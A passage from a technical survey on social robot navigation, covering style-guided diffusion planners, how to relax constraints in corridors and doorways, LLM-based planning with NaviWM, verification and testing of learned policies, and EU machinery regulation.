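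$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + w_s\,(\epsilon_{\text{scene}} - \epsilon_{\varnothing}) + \sum_i w_i\,(\epsilon_{\text{scene},\,i} - \epsilon_{\text{scene}})$$

Each ϵ is the network's estimate of the noise still in the path. The symbol ∅ marks the estimate made without any information about the scene, and *i* indexes the styles. The style weights *w*ᵢ always add up to 5, so each style has less influence when more are active.

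The designers tested the planner in 500 simulated scenes with people who didn't react to the robot. Three columns give the share of time the robot was less than 1.5 s from a collision (near-collision), in someone's immediate path (cutting off), and between two people walking together (splitting groups). The passing score runs from −1 (always keeping left) to +1 (always keeping right).

| Style setting | Reached goal (%) | Near-collision (%) | Cutting off (%) | Splitting groups (%) | Passing score |
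|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96 | 0.38 | 2.31 | 17.97 | +0.07 |
| Space +1 | 95 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.23 |
| Passing side +1 | 100 | 0.53 | 1.10 | 8.83 | +0.76 |
| Passing side −1 | 100 | 0.54 | 1.35 | 9.08 | −0.71 |
| Yielding +1 | 97 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 10.62 | −0.06 |
| Groups +1 | 100 | 0.34 | 1.18 | 7.54 | +0.02 |
| All four +1 | 100 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.97 | +0.41 |
| Space −1, groups +1 | 100 | 2.00 | 2.79 | 17.23 | −0.08 |

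Each input changed the behaviour it was meant to change, so an operator could adapt one robot to countries where people keep left or keep right. But none of the settings works as a limit. At the highest setting for groups, the robot still spent 7.5% of its time between people who were walking together. The setting for space eliminated this, because a robot that keeps well away from everyone also stays out of groups. When the user asked for little space and great respect for groups, the space setting overrode the group setting, and the robot split groups almost as often as with neutral settings. The designers say that guidance makes a style more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

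They therefore leave collision avoidance to a separate optimisation that runs after the path is complete. It stays as close to the path as it can while respecting the robot's limits on speed and acceleration, and it adds a clearance inequality for every person and obstacle at every step:

$$\lVert \mathbf p_t - \mathbf o_t^{\,j}\rVert^2 \ge (r_{\text{robot}} + r_j + 0.15)^2 - \xi_t^{\,j}$$

Here **p** is the robot's position, **o** is the position of person or obstacle *j*, the *r* terms are their radii, and 0.15 m is the required surface gap. The slack ξ allows a smaller gap, with a penalty, so the calculation rarely fails to find a solution. The software then checks the largest slack. If it exceeds a threshold chosen to rule out physical contact, the robot makes a controlled stop.

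Without this step, the success rate at neutral settings fell from 96% to 70%, and the robot collided in 4% of scenes instead of none. The optimisation assumes that everyone walks at a constant velocity, so it too can fail when someone turns. The full system ran ten times a second on a laptop tethered to a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal. The designers report that the robot avoided collisions and passed on the side they had set, but give no rates for these trials.

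## What should the robot do when it cannot meet every constraint?

When SoGuDiff finds no path with enough clearance, the robot makes a controlled stop. Adding constraints will make these stops more frequent, because a new constraint can only reduce the robot's allowed motions, and constraints that are each reasonable may together rule out every motion.

Suppose a robot drives at 1.0 m/s through a corridor 2 m wide and 10 m long, and a person enters from the other end at 1.34 m/s. Each has a radius of 0.3 m, so if both keep to opposite walls, the surface gap as they pass is 0.8 m. If the person might turn and step towards the robot, the separation formula allows the robot about 0.61 m/s at this gap, so the robot can satisfy the formula by slowing down. But if the designer also requires a gap of 1.0 m for comfort, the robot cannot pass at any speed.

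The robot can relax the comfort limit, wait outside the corridor, or back out if it is already inside. If it does none of these, it freezes. In the table, the waiting robot reaches one end of the corridor just as the person enters at the other end. In the last two rows, the robot is already 4 m inside.

| Choice | Surface gap | Robot's extra time | What the person sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass along the wall | 0.8 m | About 0.5 s | A clear choice of side, if the robot moves over early |
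| Wait outside | Over 1.0 m, if it stands well clear of the entrance | 7.5 s | Clear if it stands aside, ambiguous if it stands in the entrance |
| Back out | Over 1.0 m, if it reverses at 0.64 m/s or faster | 11.5 s | A robot retreating, perhaps only for a moment |
| Stop in the middle | 0.1 m | About 6 s | No sign of which side to take |

Passing looks best here. The Eindhoven comfort curve, extended beyond the distances tested, predicts that ratings at 0.8 m and 1.0 m differ by only about 0.1 on the seven-point scale. If the robot instead stops in the middle because it can't keep 1.0 m away, it leaves the person a gap of 0.1 m.

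### Why people make room

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

A robot may be unable to meet every constraint because it is uncertain where people will move. If its estimate of a person's sideways speed is off by 0.2 m/s, its prediction of their position is off by 0.8 m after four seconds, so the person could be almost anywhere across the corridor. Many researchers therefore tried to predict each person's movement more accurately.

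Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect prediction would not be enough. If the robot knew everyone's future path exactly but treated those paths as fixed, it would have to fit its own path between them. Each extra person would take up space and the robot would assume that nobody makes room for it, so in a dense enough crowd no acceptable path would remain. In the corridor, one person walking down the middle is enough to block the robot. The largest possible gap is then 0.1 m, and under these assumptions the separation formula requires 0.16 m even for a robot that is standing still. The 0.8 m gap exists only if the person moves 0.7 m to the side.

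People usually do move. In one of Trautman's recordings, pedestrians walking side by side open a gap for someone coming the other way. He therefore predicts the robot's path and everyone else's together. Each agent *i* has a probability distribution over its possible paths *f*ᵢ, based on observations so far, and an interaction term links them:

$$p(f_R, f_1,\dots,f_n) \propto \prod_{i<j}\prod_t\left(1-\alpha e^{-d_{ij}(t)^2/2h^2}\right)\prod_i p(f_i)$$

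Here *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between two agents, *h* sets the safety margin, and α sets the strength of the repulsion. With α = 0.99, the term multiplies the probability at each time step by 0.01 if two agents are in the same place, by 0.40 if they are *h* apart, and by 0.99 if they are 3*h* apart. Combinations in which both agents give way a little become the most probable. The robot follows its own part of the most probable combination.

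Trautman rejected the simpler assumption that people will give way to whatever the robot does, because it would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. In his model, when someone doesn't cooperate, the prediction gradually changes and the robot goes around them.

He tested this in 488 runs in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. At close to one person per square metre, the full version performed about as well as human operators. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A reactive planner based on the dynamic window approach was inadequate above 0.55 people per square metre. Overhead cameras tracked the crowd, so the results don't show how well a robot could navigate with its own sensors.

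Assuming that people will cooperate is risky because someone reading a phone may not move aside, and the robot may learn this only when it is close. The separation formula assumes that people won't cooperate. The robot can use both assumptions by planning its path as if people will move aside, while keeping its speed low enough to stop if they don't.

Freezing can also be partial. Sun, Trautman and Murphey (2024) note in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* that in earlier tests performance fell threefold between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, although robots stopped completely only at the upper figure. They simulate a robot and a pedestrian meeting at a doorway wide enough for both. A robot that predicts first and plans afterwards expects the person to leave no room, so it dodges. A robot that plans for both, but assumes the person's willingness to deviate is constant, expects the person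 to rush through the gap and does the same. When the model lets that willingness change near the door, both pass through together. This is one simulated example, but it shows that modelling cooperation badly can make a robot too aggressive.

### Deadlock at doorways and crossings

When two agents reach a doorway that has room for only one, one of them has to go first. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys such conflicts. In a social mini-game, all the preferred paths of at least two agents overlap for a time, so at least one agent must change its plan. This typically happens at doorways, intersections and narrow hallways.

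Two robots can deadlock even when both obey their safety rules, because they behave identically. Suppose they reach opposite sides of a doorway at the same moment, and each waits whenever the other might enter. Both will wait forever. If each instead tries again after two seconds, both will start and brake together. Chandra and colleagues observe that robots often stay still for safety. They distinguish safety from liveness, which means continued progress towards the goal, and note that designers usually treat safety as a hard constraint and liveness as a soft one.

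At an intersection, a small change of speed may be enough. If a robot and a person are both 3 m from the crossing point and moving at 1.0 m/s, the robot can slow to 0.75 m/s and arrive one second later. Chandra and colleagues call a solution minimally invasive if it keeps the robot on its path and changes its speed as little as possible. Stopping or going off to one side to wait is invasive. (Their printed formula minimises the resulting speed instead of the change in speed, so it would select a complete stop. This is presumably a notation error.)

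Several methods can break the symmetry. A right-hand rule determines who yields, though a fast robot with low priority may have to brake suddenly. Robots can also bid in an auction for the right to go first. ORCA-MAPF runs ORCA until the robots' average speed drops too low, then has them share their positions and plan jointly on a grid. According to the survey, this raised the success rate from 15% to 99% in some tests.

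Pedestrians don't bid in auctions or share their plans over a network, so these solutions work only partly with people. The robot has to rely on local custom or on a visible signal, such as slowing early and leaving the doorway clear. Priority can matter too. If an ambulance robot and a delivery robot meet at an intersection, either could safely go first, but the ambulance robot should.

### Weights, priorities and stages

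When a robot cannot meet every constraint, its designers need a rule for which ones to relax. They usually use a slack variable with a penalty, like the one in SoGuDiff's clearance check.

In the corridor, let *s*₁ be the shortfall in the comfort gap and *s*₂ the shortfall in the separation distance, both in metres. The robot would like to pass at 1.0 m/s, so it minimises

$$(1-v)^2 + w_1 s_1^2 + w_2 s_2^2$$

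If it has already decided to pass along the wall, the weights have these effects:

| Weight *w*₂ on separation | Speed (m/s) | Separation shortfall (m) | Comfort shortfall (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.003 | 0.20 |

A larger weight on separation slows the robot down until the shortfall almost disappears. No weight on comfort can remove the other 0.20 m, because the corridor is too narrow. Similarly, *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) notes that a larger penalty cannot remove all the slack when robots can't brake hard enough. Weights can also be too low. In *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments* (2025), badly tuned weights can allow significant safety violations so that a humanoid can follow its intended motion.

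Designers have found ways to limit the risk of relaxing safety constraints. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), a study of unmanned boats, adds slack only to the constraints that make the problem unsolvable. *Distributed Motion Planning for Multi-Robot Systems under Topological Constraints* (2026) softens its collision constraints for tests on real robots and slightly increases the safety distance to compensate. The six-legged guide robot in *Force-Compliance MPC and Robot-User CBFs for Interactive Navigation and User-Robot Safety* (2025) has separate safety constraints for itself and the person it guides. When it can't satisfy both, unequal penalties prioritize the person's safety.

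The weights also determine whether the robot passes at all. Suppose each metre of comfort shortfall counts as much as 50 seconds of delay. Passing then carries a penalty of 10 s for comfort and 0.5 s for slowing down, or 10.5 s in total, so the robot waits 7.5 s instead. In a corridor 50 m long, it would have to wait 37 s, so it passes. The designer may have intended this, but nobody could tell from the number 50 alone.

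A strict priority order prevents the robot from sacrificing a more important requirement for a less important one. The robot satisfies the most important requirement as well as it can, then the next without making the first any worse, and so on. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) does this for a robot in physical contact with people by solving a series of optimisation problems. One of them finds the smallest amount by which a limit on kinetic energy must be relaxed, without changing the motion fixed by the previous problem.

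If separation ranks first, comfort second and time third, the robot waits outside the corridor, because waiting violates neither of the first two constraints. It would wait ten minutes for someone to finish a phone call rather than pass 20 cm inside the comfort distance. If time ranks above comfort, the robot may pass closer than necessary to save a tenth of a second. A strict ranking is easy to inspect, but it ignores the size of each violation.

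In staged relaxation, the designer writes several complete sets of constraints, from strict to lenient, and the robot uses the first set it can satisfy. The sets might require a gap of 1.0 m, then 0.8 m, then 0.6 m. If the robot would have to wait too long for a 1.0 m gap, it passes at 0.8 m. If the designer instead dropped the comfort limit entirely after the first failure, the robot would no longer have any reason to keep to the wall.

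For a robot moving around people in corridors, staged relaxation seems the most practical of the three options, as long as every stage keeps the rules that protect people from injury. Developers can examine and test each stage in advance, and slack can still handle small errors within a stage.

### NaviWM: relaxing social rules in four levels

The most explicit example of staged relaxation for social navigation is NaviWM, which Wang, Ike and colleagues (2025), in *Deductive Chain-of-Thought Augmented Socially-aware Robot Navigation World Model*, present. A large language model chooses the robot's actions subject to four requirements:

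- *E*ₛ: the robot keeps the gap that suits each person's activity, for instance a larger one for people in conversation.
- *E*_d: the robot keeps a general minimum gap from everyone.
- ¬*E*_c: the robot does not overlap with anyone (*E*_c stands for a collision).
- *E*ₜ: the robot reaches its goal within 50 seconds.

An action is acceptable if it satisfies at least one of four levels (∨ means "or"):

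$$\underbrace{(E_s\wedge E_d\wedge\neg E_c\wedge E_t)}_{\text{level 1}}\vee\underbrace{(E_s\wedge\neg E_c\wedge E_t)}_{\text{level 2}}\vee\underbrace{(E_d\wedge\neg E_c\wedge E_t)}_{\text{level 3}}\vee\underbrace{(\neg E_c\wedge E_t)}_{\text{level 4}}$$

Suppose the preferred gap from a walking person is 1.0 m and the general minimum is 0.6 m. If the robot has to pass someone in the corridor, it cannot satisfy levels 1 and 2, but it can satisfy level 3 by keeping a gap of 0.8 m.

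The preference for stricter levels comes from the order in which the software tries the levels, not from the formula. Any action that satisfies level 1, 2 or 3 also satisfies level 4, so the whole formula is true exactly when level 4 is true. Level 2 is also redundant whenever the activity-specific gap is at least as large as the general minimum.

To choose an action, NaviWM first describes the scene as a graph of the robot and the people, with their positions, velocities, activities and distances, and uses templates to turn the graph into text. The prompt guides the language model through a proof in the style of the logician Gerhard Gentzen. The model proposes an action, argues that it meets each requirement, and combines these claims into level 1. A verification step checks the action for collision risk. If the action fails, the process repeats with levels 2 to 4.

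Level 4 is the weakest part of the design because it enforces the time limit as strictly as collision avoidance. If someone stands in the middle of the corridor for two minutes, waiting breaks the time limit. The robot can then satisfy level 4 only by squeezing past with a gap of 0.1 m, and no requirement limits its speed. If two people stand side by side and block the corridor, no action satisfies level 4, which contradicts Wang and colleagues' claim that a valid action always exists. When the robot can't meet both requirements, arriving late and hitting someone count equally as failures under the formula. A fifth level that requires only collision avoidance would let the robot arrive late.

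If the software reaches level 4 of the procedure, it issues that level's action even if the action has failed verification. This contradicts the claim that the robot always maintains essential safety.

The proof doesn't verify that the action meets the requirements either. It shows only that an action meeting all four separately also meets them together, which is hardly in doubt. Someone still has to check that the gap is at least 0.6 m and that the robot will arrive in time, because a language model can produce a confident but wrong answer on either point. An ordinary program could calculate the gap from the positions, reject any action that breaks the limit, and switch to a tested fallback.

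Wang and colleagues tested NaviWM in simulated crowds of five and ten people. The table compares three language models, each with a plain prompt and with NaviWM.

| | Success, 5 people | Uncomfortable interactions | Activity violations | Success, 10 people | Uncomfortable interactions | Activity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain | 0.3 | 41 | 45 | 0.3 | 70 | 115 |
| GPT-4o, NaviWM | 0.6 | 81 | 65 | 0.6 | 87 | 173 |
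| o4-mini, plain | 0.5 | 75 | 103 | 0.5 | 99 | 149 |
| o4-mini, NaviWM | 0.8 | 71 | 85 | 0.6 | 83 | 171 |
| GPT-5, plain | 0.6 | 62 | 89 | 0.4 | 87 | 170 |
| GPT-5, NaviWM | 1.0 | 51 | 71 | 0.8 | 72 | 185 |

(The paper labels the NaviWM version of o4-mini simply "GPT-o4".)

NaviWM raised the success rate in every comparison. All the rates are multiples of 0.1, which suggests about ten episodes per setting, so some of the differences could be due to chance. Newer models would probably succeed more often, but the logic would still be flawed.

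The violation counts are weaker evidence for the paper's claim of markedly better social behaviour. With the robot among ten people, activity violations rose with all three models. Wang and colleagues attribute this to successful trips lasting longer, which gives the robot more opportunities to break a rule. Dividing the counts by average trip time supports this for GPT-5, whose violation rate falls by 14%, but not for o4-mini, whose rate rises by 2%. NaviWM's trips averaged between 6 and 17 seconds, well below the 50-second limit, so the tests provide little evidence about the conflict between time and safety in level 4.

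The designers also ran NaviWM on a four-legged robot and a TurtleBot, but used only level 1 to save time, so staged relaxation remains untested on a real robot. The model produced ten actions per call, and the robot repeated them at decreasing strength while the model computed the next ten. The paper gives no success rates for these runs.

### When stopping makes things worse

Most of these methods need a final fallback, and designers usually have the robot stop. For a wheeled robot about to hit someone, this is nearly always right. But a stopped robot still takes up space, and other people have to move around it. In a simulated head-on encounter in *Legible and Proactive Robot Planning for Prosocial Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), a very cautious planner froze almost immediately, and the person had to do most of the avoiding.

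Not everyone can get around a stopped robot. If the robot stops in the middle of the 2 m corridor, it leaves 0.7 m on each side, which is enough for a slim adult but may not be enough for a wheelchair user. In a 0.9 m doorway, it leaves only 0.3 m and blocks the exit for everybody, which could be deadly in a fire. A robot stopped on a pavement might force a wheelchair user into the road. The Louisiana bill on delivery devices prohibits them from obstructing a pedestrian's right of way, and a stopped robot could violate that requirement. Stopping a humanoid by cutting its power is also dangerous if the robot then falls over.

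A stop therefore needs its own constraints on where the robot may stand, how much width it must leave, and how long it may stay before it tries to move away or calls a human operator. Where possible, the robot should prepare to stop before it has to. In the corridor, it can move to the wall as soon as the person appears and slow down as they approach. If the person makes room, the two pass each other with a gap of 0.8 m. If not, the robot stops at the wall and leaves 1.4 m free. At a doorway, it should wait to one side until it has room to go all the way through.

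## How can anyone verify that a learned policy keeps its constraints?

A designer who promises a hospital that its delivery robot will slow down near people needs evidence. A proof about the network can show that the policy obeys a rule for every input in a stated range. A search for failures can find a situation in which the robot breaks the rule, and trials show how often it does so.

| Evidence | Best possible result | Main weakness |
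|---|---|---|
| Proof about the network | No input in the stated range breaks the rule | Works mostly for small networks, and only for rules that someone can write as a formula |
| Search for failures | A concrete situation in which the robot breaks the rule | A failure may exist even if the search finds none |
| Statistics from trials | An upper bound on how often the robot breaks the rule | Applies only to conditions like those of the trials |

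### Proving one rule for every input

A rule might limit the robot to a commanded speed of 0.5 m/s whenever a person is within 1.2 m ahead. To check it, the designer uses a program called a verifier, which takes the trained network, the range of inputs to consider, and the violation to search for, here a commanded speed above 0.5 m/s. The verifier either finds an input in that range that produces such a speed or proves that none exists.

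Most networks that verifiers can handle consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). These neurons output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. An invented policy with two of them might calculate its speed *v* from the distance *d* to the person ahead and the distance *q* to the goal, both in metres:

$$h_1=\max(0,\;d-0.4),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;q-2),\qquad v=0.5\,h_1+0.1\,h_2$$

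Each neuron is either on or off, which gives four combinations. In each combination, the speed is a linear function of *d* and *q*, so its maximum is easy to find. If the goal can be up to 10 m away, the speed with both neurons on reaches 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.2 m/s when a person is 1.2 m ahead. With only the second neuron on, the robot would drive at 0.8 m/s while touching the person. Trials in a small room could miss both failures, because with goals no more than 3 m away the speed near a person never exceeds 0.5 m/s.

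The number of combinations doubles with every neuron. A network with 32 ReLUs, which is tiny by current standards, has up to 4.3 billion. Verifiers can usually rule out large groups of combinations at once, but not always. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* that deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed violation by running the network once, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. This is because a designer can wire ReLUs together as logic gates, so a verifier that was always fast could also solve a large class of logic puzzles for which nobody has found a fast method.

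The rule also has to refer to the network's inputs. The CrowdNav policy receives each person's position, so the designer can write "a person within 1.2 m ahead". Raw lidar readings don't distinguish people from walls, so the closest rule that can be proved for a lidar policy covers any object, not just people. With a camera, nobody can write down which pixel patterns show a person, so the proof has to start from the output of separate perception software and doesn't cover that software's mistakes.

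### From one decision to a whole encounter

Even if the verifier proves that the policy obeys the speed rule at every step, the robot can still reach a person. If it keeps driving at 0.5 m/s, which the rule allows, it reaches a person standing 1.2 m away after 2.4 s. To cover the whole encounter, the verifier has to link several copies of the network, one for each decision. It also needs a model of how the robot's commands and the person's movements change the next input.

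In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) calculated the starting positions from which a simulated robot with lidar would never hit an obstacle. Their method needs a complete map, stationary obstacles, linear robot dynamics and a lidar that always faces the same way. It divides the map into regions in which the lidar readings change linearly with the robot's position, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of laser beams and obstacle corners.

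In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) checked, without a map, whether a robot could keep turning on the spot forever, which is a form of freezing. They could do this because their TurtleBot3 had seven laser beams 30° apart and turned in steps of 30°, so after a right turn six of the seven readings shift by one place and only one is new. This works only if everything around the robot stands still, so it would fail as soon as someone walked past.

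Amir and colleagues trained 780 policies with three algorithms, keeping only policies that succeeded at least 96% of the time in training. They then checked each policy for six properties, three about driving forward into an obstacle when the robot could have turned away and three about endless turning. Of the 780, 752 broke at least one collision property, and 778 broke at least one of the six. They also reproduced failures of this kind on a real robot. Checks covering one decision usually took seconds, and those covering two took minutes. Checks covering twelve decisions usually took hours, and many hit the 12-hour limit.

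These results are consistent with the high success rates, because a policy fails verification if it violates a property on even one input, however rarely the robot would meet that input. They also show that policies with similar success rates can break different constraints. Policies trained with PPO broke the fewest collision properties, but 214 of the 260 could get stuck alternating between left and right, compared with 145 of the 260 trained with an older algorithm, Reinforce. Further training could also make a policy lose a property it had learned. A proof therefore covers only one set of network weights, and the designer has to repeat it after every retraining.

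A policy can also pass the checks by being overly cautious. Amir and colleagues used the verifier to find how much clear space each policy needed before it would drive forward. Of the two policies that passed all six checks, one needed twice as much space as the other.

### Listing the unsafe inputs

A yes-or-no answer treats a network with one small unsafe region the same as a network with dozens. Marzari and colleagues instead locate the unsafe regions and use them to correct the policy:

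1. During training, they record the sensor readings and actions that led to collisions.
2. After training, they define a range of similar inputs around each recorded case.
3. A probabilistic search lists the parts of each range in which the network is likely to act unsafely.
4. They remove those parts from the set of safe states, build a control barrier function from what remains, and use it to correct commands while the robot moves.

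They tested this correction on a real TurtleBot3 with a policy trained with the Lagrangian method under a limit of zero collisions. Without the correction, the robot reached its goal in 72.7% of trips and collided in 24.9%. With the correction, the figures were 100% and 0%. These averages come from ten trips past static obstacles, with no people present.

The search can miss an unsafe region, because it is probabilistic and starts from collisions that happened in training. The correction also uses the obstacle positions that the robot senses as it drives, and Marzari and colleagues did not test it without the listed regions. An ordinary barrier function might have achieved much of the improvement. (In the printed formula, the required clearance from an obstacle grows with the square of the distance to an unsafe region, so a robot 3 m from such a region would need 9 m of clearance. This is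 presumably a notation error.)

### What verifiers can handle now

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, find that methods supporting more complex rules generally need stronger assumptions and work only on smaller systems. Methods that divide the world into a finite number of states can check almost any rule about order and timing, but the number of states quickly becomes unmanageable. Reachability analysis calculates every state the robot could reach and checks whether any is unsafe. It handles larger systems, but mostly for rules of the form "reach A and avoid B". Barrier functions and similar certificates scale best but cover a narrow set of properties, such as staying inside a safe region.

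Many current verification tools work only for shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, in which signals pass in one direction from input to output. Work on larger networks has only begun, so the tools mostly cannot verify the diffusion planners and vision-language models now used in social navigation.

Reachability analysis is even harder around people, because someone who can walk in any direction could soon be anywhere in a corridor. A useful proof has to assume that people roughly keep to their course, and it holds only for people who do. Manganaris and colleagues describe a compromise from 2020, in which a real robot navigated around people using regions where those people were likely, but not guaranteed, to stay.

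A run-time monitor gives a weaker guarantee but works with any network. It checks the rule while the robot is moving and can stop the robot so a person can take over. Some monitors also predict the next few moments, so the robot can stop before it breaks the rule.

### Searching for failures

Falsification is a deliberate search for failures. It needs a simulator and a score for how well the robot keeps a rule, such as the robustness score from STL. Suppose the rule requires a surface gap of at least 0.5 m, and the search can adjust the simulated walker's speed and moment of turning. In the first run, the smallest gap is 0.8 m, so the score is 0.3. A faster walker lowers the score to 0.1, and a later turn then lowers it to −0.05, which is a violation. The designer can replay that encounter to find out what went wrong.

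The search needs no access to the network, so it works for designs that verifiers can't handle. However, it can miss violations that a verifier would find. Amir and colleagues found 1,421 violations when they searched for collisions by following the network's gradients, while the verifier found 2,126. The designer also has to limit what the simulated walker may do, because if the walker can turn into the robot at the last moment, the search will find collisions that no policy could avoid. But if the walker always cooperates, the search may find no collisions.

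### Checking recorded runs against several rules

A regulator may have neither the network nor the designer's simulator. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure that needs only recorded runs. The regulator writes each rule in STL, records 100 runs of the policy, and scores each run against each rule. For each rule, the regulator then calculates how many runs kept it, the average and worst scores, and the average score of the runs that broke it. The designer uses these results to change the reward and retrain the policy, and the regulator tests it again.

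They tried this on a car in the video game Mario Kart and on a simulated TurtleBot3 among static obstacles.

| Rule | Runs that kept it, before → after (%) | Worst score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below 90 km/h | 30 → 83 | −12 → −10 |
| Car: return to the track within 60 time steps | 8 → 99 | −19 → −19 |
| Car: don't accelerate in a sharp turn | 87 → 95 | −2.14 → −2.14 |
| Robot: end a sharp turn within 50 time steps | 9 → 36 | −0.03 → −0.03 |
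| Robot: reach the goal within 800 time steps | 18 → 54 | −1.66 → −0.88 |
| Robot: move more than 0.5 m from an obstacle within 50 time steps | 45 → 67 | −0.23 → −0.22 |

The average gain is 39.5 percentage points. The abstract reports 43.8%, apparently because a caption lists the gain for sharp turns as 53 points instead of 27. The abstract also reports a 27% improvement in smooth driving on the real robot, but this matches the simulated result, and the paper includes no pass rates for the real robot. The retrained TurtleBot policy trained for a few hundred more episodes after an initial 500, so the extra training alone may explain part of its gain.

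The worst scores changed much less than the pass rates. After retraining, the car stayed off the track too long in only one of 100 runs, but that run was as bad as the worst one before retraining. For a rule that protects pedestrians, the severity of the remaining violations matters as much as their number. Sakano and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't ensure the runs cover enough situations or include rare events.

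### What clean trials establish

Suppose a robot completes *n* independent episodes without breaking a constraint. If it really broke the constraint in a share *p* of episodes, a perfect record would have a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest violation rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 1,000 clean episodes, the bound is 0.3%, so a robot that makes 200 trips a day could still break the constraint three times every five days.

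With five constraints, the designer might test each in its own 1,000 episodes, for example closeness in a corridor and yielding at a crossing. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 25%. To be 95% confident in all five, the designer can allow each a 1% chance of error, which raises each bound to 0.46%.

| Clean episodes | Bound for one constraint | Bound for each of five |
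|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.46% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.046% |

If the robot instead kept all five constraints in the same 1,000 episodes, the 0.3% bound applies without adjustment to the chance of breaking at least one of them. Testing them together is therefore more efficient, as long as the episodes give the robot a real opportunity to break each constraint.

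Marzari and colleagues' real robot made ten trips without a collision, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%, about the same as the rate without the correction. If they ran ten trips for each of the three policies they tested, the upper bound is 9.5%. To bound the rate at one in a million, a robot would need about three million trips without a collision, which would take 41 years at 200 trips a day.

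The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent and resemble those the robot will encounter in use. A thousand trips past the same ten employees provide less evidence than a thousand trips past strangers, and trips in a simulator bound the violation rate only for simulated people.

### Why success rates hide violations

Along with the violation rate for each constraint, a designer should report the share of episodes in which the robot kept every constraint, because the separate rates don't determine that share. Suppose the robot breaks each of five constraints in 20 out of 1,000 episodes, or 2%. If the violations all occur in the same 20 episodes, 2% of episodes contain a violation. If no two occur in the same episode, 10% do. If they are independent, about 9.6% do.

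A success rate usually doesn't measure whether a robot kept its constraints, because it counts trips that reach the goal without a collision. If the robot passes someone too closely, cuts off a second person and blocks a doorway, the trip still counts as a success. In the *ROVER* tests, the retrained TurtleBot reached its goal in 87 of 100 runs, but it kept the rule on sharp turns in only 36 runs, the time limit in 54, and the rule on lingering near obstacles in 67. Based on these figures, it could have kept all three in anywhere from 0 to 36 runs.

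### Properties that depend on people's reactions

A verifier might prove that the robot always stays at least 0.5 m from a modelled person, but not that people find this distance comfortable. Comfort, legibility and politeness depend on how people react, so a proof about these properties can cover only a modelled observer, and the model's settings are guesses about real people.

User studies can test these guesses. Suppose at least 80% of people must be able to tell which side the robot will pass on while it is still 3 m away. With 45 participants, the number in each of Goyal and colleagues' groups, at least 41 would have to answer correctly for the designer to be 95% confident that the robot meets this requirement. If 36 answered correctly, that would be 80% of the sample, but the true share could easily be lower.

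Repeated runs with the same person provide less evidence than runs with new people. Jafari and colleagues collected 480 runs from 32 volunteers. Even if every run had been comfortable, they could only have concluded from 32 people that at most 8.9% of people would be uncomfortable. Treating the 480 runs as independent would lower that bound to 0.6%, which is far too optimistic. Both bounds apply only to people like the volunteers, who were mostly young and used to robots.

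A sensible approach is to use a study to choose a measurable limit, such as a gap that people rate highly enough, and then use proofs or trials to check that the robot keeps to it. A second study with the finished robot can show whether people are comfortable around it. The designer would need to repeat the second study if the robot's body or speed changed much, since both affect how people judge distance.

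### What regulators accept

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 is due to apply from January 2027. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, the law aims to better cover autonomous mobile machinery and AI modules that use learning to ensure safety functions. Manufacturers normally assess their own products, according to CEMA's *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by a farm machinery trade association. But six categories of product need an outside assessor. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists one of them as safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions.

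Whether a navigation policy falls into this category depends partly on what "self-evolving" means. Many policies stop learning before the robot is sold, so a manufacturer could argue that their behaviour no longer evolves. Intertek (2025) interprets the term more broadly, to include behaviour learned during training. This interpretation is not official, and Intertek would benefit from it because it sells testing and certification.

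The other condition is that the learned component ensures a safety function. If a separate, hand-written filter prevents collisions, the manufacturer can argue that the policy doesn't perform one. The argument is weaker if the filter relies on a learned person detector, because the filter can't protect someone the detector misses.

The rules changed again in July 2026, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies its high-risk requirements directly. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, if a manufacturer follows the relevant standards under the AI Act, its product is presumed to comply.

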